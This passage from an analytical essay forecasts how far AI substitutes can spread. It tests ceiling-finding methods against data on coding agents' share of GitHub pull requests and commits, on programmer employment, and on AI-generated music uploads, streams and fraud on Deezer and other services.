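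This turns a limit on cost into a ceiling, but the ceiling is only as accurate as its inputs. If the first reading should have been 0.7%, the ceiling drops from 16% to 11%, and it could be much lower still if many buyers refuse AI altogether.

### Finding a limit before reaching it

Asking people why they don't buy can reveal a limit while a company is still growing. In *Invisible asymptotes*, Eugene Wei, Amazon's first analyst in strategic planning, uses the title phrase for ceilings that a company will hit if it continues on its current path. Amazon asked customers who had just placed an order why they didn't buy more often, and hired a research firm to ask people who had never shopped there why not. Both groups said the reason was shipping fees.

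Amazon first tried to persuade customers to accept shipping fees by showing them at checkout that they still saved money compared with driving to a bookshop. Customers didn't care. Amazon then offered free shipping on orders of $25 or more, but people held back their orders until they reached that amount. Amazon Prime removed the obstacle by charging for shipping in advance, and Wei describes the change in demand as stunning.

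The shipping-fee example is one insider's account of a success, and shipping fees were an unusually simple obstacle that customers could name. People's reasons for avoiding AI may be harder to put into words, and some who object to it in a survey will buy it when it is cheap. The method still improves on extrapolating from current market share because it takes into account people who aren't yet customers.

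### Signs of a niche or an early market

Repeat use among people who have tried the substitute is especially informative when trying it costs little. A 0.5% share could mean that 20% of buyers have tried the product and use it for 2.5% of their purchases, or that 1% have tried it and use it for half. If everyone else tried it and behaved the same way, its share would reach 2.5% in the first case and 50% in the second. Both figures are probably too high, since the people who try a product first tend to be the ones it suits best.

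Light use among newcomers doesn't necessarily mean they are rejecting a technology. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed the first time, yet nearly all of Iowa's corn ended up hybrid. Following the same people over time is better than averaging newcomers with long-time users. Heavy use can also mislead if customers are tied to a contract. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, notes that people rarely abandon a technology that was costly to adopt, but that practices that cost little to start, such as diets, can spread and vanish.

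*Share within the most favourable segment* suggests an upper limit for the rest of the market. A segment is a group of buyers or uses with similar needs, such as one programming language for code. If the share is 25% and rising where AI is cheapest and mistakes matter least, there may be room elsewhere. If it has levelled off at 5% there, a forecaster needs a strong reason to expect more in harder segments. It is a mistake to assume that everyone else will behave like enthusiasts. Wei thought that Twitter had already reached almost everyone who would like it, because its heavy users loved the dense stream of short texts but most other people were put off by it. A forecaster who divides a market finely enough will also find some segment with a high share by chance.

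*Spread across segments* suggests further growth when the share rises first in the segments with the best conditions and then in segments less and less like them. A segment where the share is still zero may be one that suppliers haven't reached yet. Breeders had to develop hybrid corn separately for each region, so it covered 10% of the corn land in parts of Iowa by 1936 but didn't reach that level in parts of Alabama until after 1948. Southern farmers couldn't have bought good seed much earlier. A share that is the same everywhere, including places where AI could hardly do the work, is suspicious because a detector's false positives would produce the same pattern.

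*Share among new buyers* shows what people choose when they have no old habits or equipment to give up. If new buyers make up 5% of a market and AI has 10% of their purchases and none of anyone else's, its overall share is 0.5%. That share would rise towards 10% as newcomers replaced existing buyers, even if nobody changed their mind. Old equipment can hide such a preference for decades. In the late 1800s, British makers of sodium carbonate, a chemical used in glass and soap, were slow to replace the outdated Leblanc process with the Solvay process, which David attributes to the durable plants they had already paid for. But new buyers are often small and short of money, and they may move to human work once they can afford it.

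*The price gap* is the money each buyer saves after counting every cost of using the substitute. Hall cites an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that adopting networked computer systems costs about ten times as much as the hardware. Suppose a human illustration costs $100, while an AI one costs $1 plus $40 for someone to select and correct it. The buyer saves $59, and making the AI free would add only $1 to that, so cheaper AI can't bring in many more buyers, though cheaper checking could. A wide price gap alongside a tiny market share can therefore be a bad sign for the substitute, because it shows that most buyers have some other reason to stay away. The gap can also shrink because the older technology improves, as when sailing ships became much more productive in the nineteenth century while competing with steam.

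*Blind quality comparisons*, in which people judge AI and human work without knowing which is which, separate objections to quality from objections to AI. If buyers prefer the AI version about half the time, average quality is no longer what stops them. This result alone doesn't show that AI is about to take over, though people often read it that way. If AI's market share is still 0.5% and buyers know about the substitute, further gains in average quality may do little, and growth has to come from changes in trust, habit or access.

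A forecaster can repeat the test with the AI items labelled. The drop in preference is a rough estimate of how many buyers refuse AI at any quality, although people who object to a label in a test may not check for one when they buy. Blind tests can also overstate quality because they often use short samples, and a buyer who depends on the work cares more about the worst result in a hundred than the average one.

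### Gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a company or public body that can block or promote a product, such as a regulator, an app store or a streaming service. Gatekeepers can set a ceiling that has little to do with what buyers want. Hall mentions gas refrigerators, which failed despite their apparent efficiency because General Electric and Westinghouse were backing electricity.

Genetically engineered crops allow a comparison of an open market with a restricted one. According to USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, seed companies introduced engineered varieties of major crops in 1996, and these now account for more than 90% of the corn, upland cotton and soybeans that American farmers plant. The European Union has approved only one engineered crop for growing, an insect-resistant corn called MON810, and many member states ban even that. Spain has about 95% of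 the EU's engineered crop area (Guerrero, 2025, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*). According to Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors engineered crops, the EU total was about 70,000 hectares in 2024, less than half the 2013 peak and under 1% of EU corn land.

American farmers plant almost nothing but engineered corn, yet a forecaster who fitted a curve to the European figures would conclude that farmers have little use for it. Regulation explains only part of the difference. Spanish farmers are free to plant MON810, but it covers only 17.6% of their corn land. It protects against corn borers, insects that do more damage in some regions than in others, while American farmers can choose among many engineered varieties with other advantages. By approving only one variety, the EU has limited the quality of the engineered corn available as well as where farmers can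 grow it.

The EU's restriction also applies to growing engineered crops, not to eating them. Guerrero describes Spain as a major consumer of engineered animal feed, so the supply share and the use share differ greatly. A gatekeeper that controls only one route to the customer may affect use less than one would expect from its own statistics.

Open access favours growth. So does a high share in the places that allow the substitute, because it shows demand that would appear elsewhere if the rules changed. But gatekeepers may react to the share itself. A platform may ignore a substitute at 0.5% and restrict it at 5%, when complaints arrive, or start promoting it when it becomes profitable. Promoters can also withdraw their support, as television makers did when they stopped building 3D into their sets.

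Access can be combined with the other signs in a rough estimate of the ceiling:

ceiling = part of the market open to AI × part of its buyers who would accept AI × part of their purchases that would go to AI

Suppose a forecaster expects gatekeepers to leave 60% of a market open, half the buyers there to accept AI work, and those buyers to use it for 40% of their purchases. The ceiling is then 12%. With lower guesses of 40%, 30% and 25%, it is 3%, and with higher guesses of 80%, 70% and 60%, it is 34%. The three guesses tend to rise and fall together, which makes these extremes more likely than if they were independent. A scandal over AI work would make both buyers and gatekeepers more cautious, and a clear gain in quality could win over both.

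## Code: a small share that grew fast

Code is the clearest case so far of an AI substitute growing from about one percent of a market to a large share of it, so a forecaster can test the steps against what happened.

Most of the figures count either commits, which are saved sets of changes, or pull requests, which bundle one or more commits for a project's owners to review and merge. Programmers differ in how often they commit, so one may make twenty small commits and another a single large one, even if each ends up with one pull request. Both counts measure the supply of code, not its quality.

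### How fast the share grew

The longest series comes from Louis Abraham, who used a program to sort GitHub pull request descriptions into eight writing styles based on their words, without defining the styles in advance. According to the project's notes, which Gruber (2026) quotes, one style rose from 1.0% of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Gruber attributes this style to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The odds that a description was in this style doubled 6.3 times in about 18 months, or once every 2.8 months.

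The 1.0% is a doubtful starting point. Claude Code, the Anthropic agent behind most agent-marked pull requests today, launched only in February 2025, so some of that share probably came from people who happened to write that way. They have the same effect as a detector's false positives. If they account for 0.9% of descriptions, AI's true share started at 0.1% and its odds doubled in under two months. Claude may also have written descriptions for code that people wrote.

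In GitHub's data, the odds that a pull request's first draft came from an agent doubled about every 3.5 months between March and September 2026, when the agents' share passed 40%. The series counts only pull requests whose first draft came from an agent that GitHub could detect, so it gives a minimum for that share, and it doesn't measure lines of code (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

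A rough estimate for September 2025 suggests that growth was speeding up. Claw Times (2026) repeats a report by The Information that agents opened about 4 million pull requests that month. According to GitHub, programmers and bots merged 43.2 million a month in 2025 and must have opened more, so the agents' share was at most about 9%. If the total opened was between 43 and 60 million, the odds that a pull request came from an agent doubled every four to six months over the following half-year. Extending that pace from March 2026 would have given a share of 29–37% for September 2026, below the actual figure. EconoTimes reports that GitHub saw activity pick up around June, as models and agent tools improved, but did not credit any single cause.

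*A year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counts commits with an explicit AI marker in 5,682 GitHub repositories (project folders) behind the most widely used open-source packages. The share of commits with a marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, but almost all of the rise came by March. From then until July it stayed between 4.58% and 5.32%, while GitHub's figure for pull requests was partway through a rise from 17% to 40%.

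| Series | From | To | Odds doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in Claude's style | 1.0%, start of 2025 | 45%, mid-2026 | 2.8 months |
| Pull requests that agents started | 17%, March 2026 | over 40%, September 2026 | 3.5 months or less |
| Marked commits, critical packages | 0.48%, August 2025 | 5.32%, July 2026 | 3.1 months |
| The same, since spring | about 5%, March 2026 | 5.32%, July 2026 | no clear growth |
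| Commits with an agent as author, same packages | 0.40%, August 2025 | 0.41%, July 2026 | none |

The choice of projects matters even more than the choice of marker. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found that under one percent of commits to fifteen large projects declared AI use in the first half of 2026. Using O'Grady's two kinds of marker, the study of critical packages found 0.54% for those fifteen projects and 3.57% for its own wider set. That gap equals 2.8 doublings of the odds, or eight to ten months of growth at the rates in the table.

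The Coding Agents Index, Amplifying's running count of agent signatures on public GitHub, is the most detailed source and the least steady. Amplifying warns that its counts are minimums. In its samples of recent pull requests, the agent-marked share was 32.5% in late September (*Agent Trends*, 2026), 21% at the end of October and 17.8% at the end of November. This drop may not be real, because Amplifying also shows Google's agent Jules falling from about 23,000 marked pull requests a week to nine within a month, and GitHub's Copilot agent from 12,000 to 170, which looks more like broken tracking than a fall in use. (Amplifying does call Copilot's earlier, slower decline real.) The same report lists 4.2 million pull requests for Claude Code over its whole history but 1.9 million in a single week. The index is good enough to establish that agents open at least a sixth of public pull requests,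 but it is too unsteady for fitting a growth curve.

### A forecast checked against commits

In February 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Claude Code was writing 4% of public GitHub commits and forecast that, on its current path, it would write "20%+ of all daily commits by the end of 2026" (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*). The forecast has become a standard reference for the growth of AI code.

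Going from 4% to 20% takes 2.6 doublings of the odds, so the forecast required one doubling about every four months, which was slower than the latest growth. According to Amplifying's *Claude Code*, Anthropic pointed out that the 4% was double the figure of a month earlier. At that rate, the share would have passed 20% before May.

With four weeks of the year left, the forecast has probably missed by its own measure. Amplifying counted 3.8 million commits with Claude Code's signature in the week of 23 November. Nobody has published a matching total for public commits, but several GitHub figures suggest how large it might be.

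| Total to divide by | Commits or contributions per week | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|
| All GitHub commits, public and private, September 2026 | 1.7 billion | 0.2% |
| All commits, as GitHub's chief operating officer gave them in April | 275 million | 1.4% |
| Public open-source contributions, average for the year to September | 48 million | 8% |
| Total at which the forecast would be right | 19 million | 20% |

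The third row is closest to what SemiAnalysis measured, though contributions include other activity, such as comments, and the November total was probably above the year's average. The forecast would come true only if public commits were well under half of that average. The index's highest recent count, 11.5 million signed commits in the week to 25 October, is hard to believe, because the next week's count was 3 million while marked pull requests stayed at 1.6 million. It would bring the share in the third row to 24%.

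The forecast would have come closer if it had been about pull requests. On 30 November, Claude Code's marker was on 17.5% of all new public pull requests, just short of 20%. If SemiAnalysis had forecast AI agents' combined share of pull requests, GitHub's September figure would have confirmed it three months early.

The result for commits was different because the total grew so much. Smith (2026) reports in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports a sixfold rise. If the total grows fivefold, a product must increase its output 25-fold for its share to grow fivefold.

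The surge also suggests that counting signatures misses most agent commits. If people committed as often by hand in September 2026 as a year before, they made at most a fifth of that month's commits, and agents and other automation made the rest. Most of those commits are unsigned or sit in private repositories, so Claude Code's real share of all commits could be above 20% and no one outside GitHub could check. SemiAnalysis also switched from "public commits" to "all daily commits" within two sentences, so its forecast can't be scored unambiguously.

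GitHub's published commit totals don't all use the same definition. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) reports a figure of 1 billion commits for 2025 from the company's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle. According to Rojas, the 2026 annual report gives 12.9 billion for the year to September 2025 and 34.3 billion for the year after. Commits grew 2.7 times between those two years on matching definitions, but comparing the 34.3 billion with Daigle's 1 billion would wrongly suggest growth of 34 times.

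### Whether agents replaced other pull requests

GitHub's figures imply that people opened more pull requests even as the agents' share rose from 17% to 40%. The company counted 110 million agent-started pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Dividing those counts by the agents' shares shows that the total more than doubled. If the total had stayed fixed, the same rise in share would have meant that people opened far fewer.

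| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by agents | about 18 million | 110 million |
| Agents' share | 17% | over 40% |
| All pull requests | about 108 million | at most 275 million |
| All others | about 90 million | at most 165 million |

The last two rows are calculations that GitHub did not publish, so the inputs need checking. The Information's figure for March, more than 17 million, is consistent with the 18 million. "About six times" could mean 5.5 to 6.5, which would put the other pull requests in March between 83 and 98 million. GitHub's total of 1.3 billion merged pull requests over twelve months averages 108 million a month, which is plausible for a year that ended far above its starting level.

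The September figure for pull requests without a detected agent is an upper limit, because GitHub said only that agents started "more than 40%" of the total. If agents started 45%, the other pull requests numbered 134 million. Those would have fallen to March's 90 million only if the agent share was 55%, and GitHub, which sells coding agents, is very unlikely to have described 55% as "more than 40%". Pull requests without a detected agent therefore almost certainly increased between March and September.

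That doesn't mean people opened more of them. Some come from simpler bots, such as those that update a project's dependencies, which opened 7.4% of the public pull requests in Amplifying's latest sample. Others come from agents that GitHub failed to detect. Suppose people and the simpler bots together opened 90 million in September, the same as in March, and undetected agents opened the other 75 million. Agents would then have opened 67% of all pull requests, and GitHub would have detected only about three in five of the agents' pull requests, which is low but not absurd.

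The calculation rules out a one-for-one replacement of human pull requests by agent ones, but it doesn't measure how much work people did on each pull request. Rojas reports that 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, so reviewers have more to read. But among 268 merged agent pull requests in established projects, Amplifying found that 56% had no human reviewer other than the author.

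### Programmers' jobs

The evidence suggests that employment has fallen among young programmers, but the decline began too early for agents to explain it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had kept growing. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% relative to the least exposed occupations, even after controlling for firm-wide shocks.

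But in August 2025, only 0.48% of commits to critical packages carried an AI marker. If AI caused the fall in jobs, it did so through chatbots and code completion, which these shares don't measure, or through managers' expectations. Programming jobs could also have fallen for other reasons: technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose in 2022, and a tax change that year made software development more expensive for American firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the wider pattern held when they left out technology firms, which weakens these explanations for exposed jobs in general. Their finding doesn't rule them out for programmers, many of whom work at technology firms.

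*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) uses résumés and job advertisements from 285,000 American firms. From 2023, junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall came mostly from slower hiring rather than more dismissals. This is consistent with experienced programmers using AI tools to do small tasks that once went to beginners. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to change their hiring anyway.

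Broader studies have found much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, to official records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, Anthropic, March 2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed jobs, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into them.

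These results are compatible, because a fall in junior hiring in one profession barely moves a national average. All of them use data from before the summer of 2026, so none covers what happened to programmers once agents were starting 40% of pull requests. The drop in junior jobs came before the jump in the measured share, so if AI caused the drop, a forecaster who waited for the share to rise would have missed the first losses.

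### What was visible at one percent

In the first half of 2025, AI's share of code was about one percent, and forecasters had no reliable growth rate. In the record of past substitutes, three in ten passed 10% of their market within five years. Several facts already justified a higher probability for AI in code.

Programmers could check code quickly because they have long written automated tests, small programs that run the code and report whether it behaves as it should. These tests often reveal a mistake within minutes and at almost no cost. Programmers can also install an agent without a platform's permission. GitHub, the biggest platform, had reasons to help because it belongs to Microsoft and sells agents itself. Most recently, it gave enterprise customers every Copilot feature without a separate subscription (Constantin 2026, *GitHub Universe*).

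Models were also improving fast. The length of task that AI could complete, as measured by METR, was doubling every four to seven months, and O'Laughlin and colleagues treated each doubling as opening more of the market. They also compared an agent's cost of $6–7 a day with $350–500 for an American knowledge worker. That comparison understates the agent's cost because it leaves out the hours someone spends directing and correcting it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 84% used AI or planned to, and 31% used agents.

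Other evidence from the same months pointed the opposite way. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. A careful forecaster could have read this as a sign that agents would stay a niche product for beginners and small projects.

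The early adopters also looked like a niche. In *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, ten repositories account for 41% of all AI-marked commits, and the typical active repository has none. Packages for Microsoft's .NET platform lead the large groups at 6.8%, but the figure drops to 0.9% without the repositories that belong to Microsoft and its affiliated projects. Anyone who tracked only GitHub's Copilot agent, the most visible at the time, would have missed the growth. It supplied nearly all of the commits with an agent as author, and the share of such commits rose during the year but ended where it began. The growth came from Claude Code, which added its name as co-author to 97 commits in December 2025 and 2,037 in March.

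The timing of that jump was the hardest thing to predict. It followed the release of two new Claude models in February 2026, and a forecaster could have expected better models without knowing which one would make programmers change their habits. The growth in total volume was nearly as hard to predict. Past substitutes mostly competed for existing sales, whereas agents made it so easy to start a change to a program that, if GitHub's share was close to 40%, the number of pull requests more than doubled in half a year.

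On this evidence, a forecaster in mid-2025 could have defended about a 50% chance that agents would start 10% of pull requests within two years. A confident forecast that they would start 40% by September 2026 would have been too strong, because the ratio of agent-started to other pull requests had to double six times in about 15 months.

### How much further it could go

If the odds keep doubling every 3.5 months, agents will start about 69% of GitHub pull requests in March 2027. That is less than two doublings ahead, about as far ahead as a fitted curve is reliable. Some firms are already past that level. Anthropic said in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the new code the company merges into its products (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). A company that makes the agent is the most favourable segment, so its share is closer to an upper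 limit than to a forecast for banks or hospitals.

The share also varies widely by programming language. In October, agents had marked 42.6% of public pull requests in Swift, the language of iPhone apps, and 16.3% in Vue, which programmers use to build web pages. C and C++ were among the lowest in July, at 13.3% and 11.6%, but then grew faster than any other language, with about four times as much agent activity in October as in August. This late growth in slow segments suggests a higher ceiling for agents' share, if the index's counts for those months are accurate.

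Limits on computing capacity and human attention could slow this growth. GitHub added 4 million processor cores this year to keep up, and Smith describes a rebuild of its storage system meant to handle up to 35 times as many writes. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, uses the term "verification debt" for the growing amount of agent-written code that nobody has properly checked. If reviewers were becoming the limit, projects would be merging a smaller share of what agents propose, and there is only a faint sign of that. The share of Claude Code's pull requests that projects merged fell from 92% in the summer to 91.1% in the December index, and the share for OpenAI's Codex fell from 87.5% to 84.7%.

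## Music: large supply, little listening

AI's share of music uploads has moved very differently from its share of listening, since anyone can upload a generated song but listening depends on demand. The French streaming service Deezer has published figures for both. The upload figures for January to September 2025 come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), those for November from Deezer (2025) and those for January 2026 from Deezer (2026). Later upload figures come from Deezer's April, July and October releases. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

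| Date | AI tracks a day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks a day | AI share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | 0.5% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 | 1–3% |
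| October 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 | 1–3% |

The odds that a new track was fully AI-generated doubled about every five months between January 2025 and April 2026. They doubled every four and a half months until September 2025, then slowed to doubling every seven months.

AI tracks did not replace other uploads. Deezer received about 90,000 non-AI tracks a day both at the start of 2025 and in mid-2026, while the number of AI tracks rose ninefold.

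Between mid-November 2025 and late January 2026, AI music's share of streams on Deezer at least doubled and may have grown sixfold, although its share of uploads rose only from 34% to 39%. Listeners rarely change their habits that much in eleven weeks. A wave of fake plays or a change in what Deezer counts could have caused the jump.

Deezer's running totals may reflect such a change. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and Wendel puts the total at more than 42 million by August 2026, a rise of almost 29 million in eight months. The daily upload figures for those months add up to only about 19 million. The other ten million may be older tracks that Deezer rescanned, and relabelling old tracks raises AI's measured share of streams even if listening habits stay the same.

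### Taking out the fake plays

Most streams of AI tracks on Deezer are fraudulent. Typically, someone uploads a large number of tracks and has bots play them to collect royalties. A rough correction is

genuine AI share = AI share of streams × (1 - fraudulent part of AI streams)

Deezer reported in autumn 2025 that up to 70% of AI streams were fraudulent, and in January 2026 it raised the figure to up to 85%. The increase does not show that fraud got worse, because the 85% also describes 2025. Deezer says the rate varied "depending on the month", so 85% is the figure for the worst month of that year. The notes to Deezer's April release give 85% for 2025 and up to 70% for "today".

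| AI share of streams | Fraudulent part | Genuine AI listening, as a share of all streams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (autumn 2025) | 70% | 0.15% |
| 1–3% (since January 2026) | 85% | 0.15–0.45% |
| 1–3% (since January 2026) | 70% | 0.3–0.9% |

The 70% and 85% fraud rates are both maximums, so genuine listening to AI music was a larger share of streams in any month with less fraud. If half the AI streams were fake in some month of 2026, genuine listening to AI music was 0.5–1.5% of all streams that month. Fake plays that Deezer failed to detect would make the true share lower. Excluding fraudulent streams from the total as well would barely change these figures, since only 8% of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent in 2025.

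AI tracks also account for a minority of streaming fraud on Deezer. If AI tracks get 1–3% of streams and 85% of those are fake, fake AI streams make up 0.9–2.6% of all streams, or between a tenth and a third of the 8% that Deezer finds to be fraudulent.

### Tripled or flat

With the 85% correction, genuine listening may have tripled since autumn 2025 or not grown at all.

The 2026 figures alone don't show whether the share rose or fell either. Between January and June it could have risen from 1% to 3%, which would mean its odds doubled about every three months, as fast as those of coding agents, or it could have fallen from 3% to 1%, a loss of two-thirds. The October figure may not be a new measurement, because Wendel repeats the range and the 2025 fraud figure in the same words as before.

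The number of AI tracks that Deezer had tagged tripled between the end of 2025 and August 2026. If AI's share of streams stayed flat over that period, each track was getting about a third as many plays as before, and new uploads were mostly competing with older AI tracks. If the share also tripled, plays per track held steady and listening grew as fast as supply. These two cases would lead to opposite forecasts. A forecaster could tell them apart if Deezer published AI's share of streams each month, to two decimal places, with fraudulent streams removed.

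AI music makes up more than a third of deliveries to Apple Music but less than 0.5% of usage. TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’* gives the second figure as 0.5% of *users*, which is a very different measure. If 0.5% of users spent a tenth of their listening on AI tracks, AI's share of usage would be 0.05%.

Fraud is much rarer at Apple than at Deezer. According to Music In Africa, Apple's letter to the industry said that manipulated streams make up less than 0.5% of activity. Apple has not said how many of these are on AI tracks, so its genuine AI share could be anything from almost zero to 0.5%. Deezer's corrected share of 0.15–0.45% falls within that range, so the two companies' figures are compatible.

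### What the platforms' rules do to the figure

Deezer leaves fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. It also keeps them out of its charts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). In July, Deezer announced that it would remove AI tracks that fraudsters use and those that nobody plays. In October, it announced a switch, due in December, that lets users remove AI tracks, albums and artists from their search results.

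A simple model shows roughly how much Deezer's ban on recommending AI music could matter. Suppose half of all listening comes from recommendations and playlists, where Deezer doesn't allow AI music, and people choose the other half themselves. If Deezer recommended AI tracks as often as people choose them, AI's share of listening would double. If only 30% of listening came from recommendations and playlists, AI's share would rise by a factor of 1.4. On these assumptions, lifting the ban would raise AI's genuine share from 0.15–0.45% to at most 0.3–0.9%.

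The model leaves out two things that could make the effect larger. People often save a song that a service recommended and play it for years, so a ban also reduces how often they later choose AI tracks themselves. A service could also recommend AI tracks more often than people choose them, for example because it pays less for them. The AI share of listening could then rise as high as the share the service controls.

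AI music gets under 0.5% of usage on Apple's service, which is a reason to doubt that the ban alone explains the low listening. The measures in Apple's letter are mostly about labelling and fraud. Apple removes AI songs if most of their streams are manipulated, and its distributors will eventually have to declare AI content, but listeners can't see the labels yet.

Spotify, the largest service, has published counts of tracks but apparently no share of streams. *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Spotify removed more than 50 million "AI slop and spam" tracks from recommendations in a year. *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen* (Schlinger, 2026) describes the same 50 million as probably AI-generated and dates the removals to 2026. Fifty million is about a fifth of the number of tracks that all audio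 services together held at the end of 2025.

McNeal also reports that Spotify has deleted more than 75 million spam tracks in total. Spotify gave the same number in September 2025, according to Music In Africa, so it may not reflect any new deletions. None of these counts measures listening.

AI labels may matter more in the coming year. Euronews' *Spotify moves to expose the AI-generated artists flooding its platform* (2026) reports that Spotify will put "AI Persona" badges on AI-generated artists, and YouTube Music has recently added AI labels. YouTube doesn't seem to have published what share of its listening goes to AI music either.

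### Listening that streaming services don't count

People also listen to AI songs inside the apps that make them. The biggest of these is Suno, which turns a written prompt into a finished song. Schomer's *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (2026) reports that Suno has about 2 million subscribers and a valuation of roughly $2.5 billion. Suno has released no comparable listening figure, but if each subscriber plays ten generated songs a day in the app, that makes 3.6 billion plays in half a year. The *Midyear Report* (2026) from Luminate, a music data company, counted 2.8 trillion audio streams worldwide in the first half of 2026. Suno's plays would equal 0.13% of those, nearly as much as the lowest estimate of genuine AI listening on Deezer. At fifty songs a day they would equal 0.65%. Neither percentage includes people who use Suno for free.

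This uncounted listening may grow because of the record companies' lawsuits. Universal and Warner settled with Udio, another song generator, in late 2025, and Warner settled with Suno. Schomer reports that under these agreements Udio will block all downloads and Suno will let only paying subscribers download songs, up to a limit. Both are turning into places to stream music as well as make it. If the limits hold, AI's share of streams on Deezer or Spotify could fall even as people listen to more AI music.

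AI-assisted songs are also missing from the count. Deezer does not usually tag tracks made partly with AI, and its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says they are harder to detect. In Luminate's survey, 18% of American musicians had used AI to edit or remix existing music. When a producer generates a string section instead of hiring players, the players lose work, but every figure above counts the song as human.

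### Evidence that the share could grow

Listeners mostly can't tell that a song is AI-generated. In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos, working for Deezer, played three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, to 9,000 adults in eight countries. It asked which tracks were fully AI-generated, and 97% of people answered incorrectly.

The 97% failure rate is less dramatic than it sounds. If passing meant getting all three tracks right, as Deezer's description implies, 87.5% of people would fail by guessing at random. People did worse than that, probably because they assume that music is human. Someone who called four tracks in five human, regardless of what they heard, would fail about 97% of the time. The test also used only three songs and didn't ask whether people liked them. The result is still decent evidence that poor sound isn't what keeps AI's share low, which leaves habit, access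 and dislike of the idea as possible explanations.

Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% arrived with at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. They had built those playlists on other services, so this is the closest thing to a figure for the companies that publish none. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no such tracks.

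But having at least one AI track is a weak measure. If AI tracks were spread at random and each person had 500 tracks, 57% of people would have at least one if 0.17% of tracks were AI. With 200 tracks each, the AI share would be 0.42%. Both figures are close to the corrected share of streams on Deezer. AI tracks probably cluster in the libraries of people who like them, which would make the true share higher. False alarms would make it lower. If Deezer's detector wrongly flags one human track in 10,000, about 5% of 500-track libraries would contain a false alarm.

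Some AI acts have reached Billboard's American charts. "Walk My Walk", by the AI country act Breaking Rust, reached number one on the country digital song chart in November 2025, DW reports. That chart counts paid downloads, which most listeners no longer buy, so a few thousand sales can be enough to reach number one. Xania Monet is a stronger example because its songs also reached a radio chart. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs, and Monet has a multimillion-dollar record deal, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*.

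These acts still get few streams. Schomer lists 14 popular AI artists whose audio and video streams in the US totaled 522 million from their first releases to February 2026. That total equals 0.07% of the audio streams Americans played in the first half of 2026 alone. The artists' first jumps in popularity came at about the same time as improvements to Suno's model, which suggests that better songs attract more listeners, though Schomer notes that playlists and recommendations could also explain the jumps.

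The most popular AI track worldwide in early 2026 was "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)", which ranked 282nd with 228 million streams in 24 weeks. It owes some of its audience to the song it is based on, a 2013 hit by the Belgian singer Stromae. The next most popular AI track ranked 2,185th. Luminate's top five, which include both AI-assisted and fully generated songs, together had about 0.016% of global streams. If AI's genuine share is a few tenths of a percent everywhere, nearly all of it comes from many obscure tracks.

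### Evidence for a low ceiling

Schomer found that American interest in AI music fell during 2025. The survey asked people aware of generative AI whether knowing a song was made with it would make them more or less interested in listening. The share who said more, minus the share who said less, fell from -13% in May to -20% in November, and from -6% to -16% among the youngest listeners.

With about 1,700 people in each round, chance alone could produce a difference of about five points, so the overall fall is probably real. The ten-point fall among the young is less certain because it is based on about 450 people per round. Schomer suggests that musicians' campaigns against AI and general weariness with it may be responsible, but the survey included no question about the reasons.

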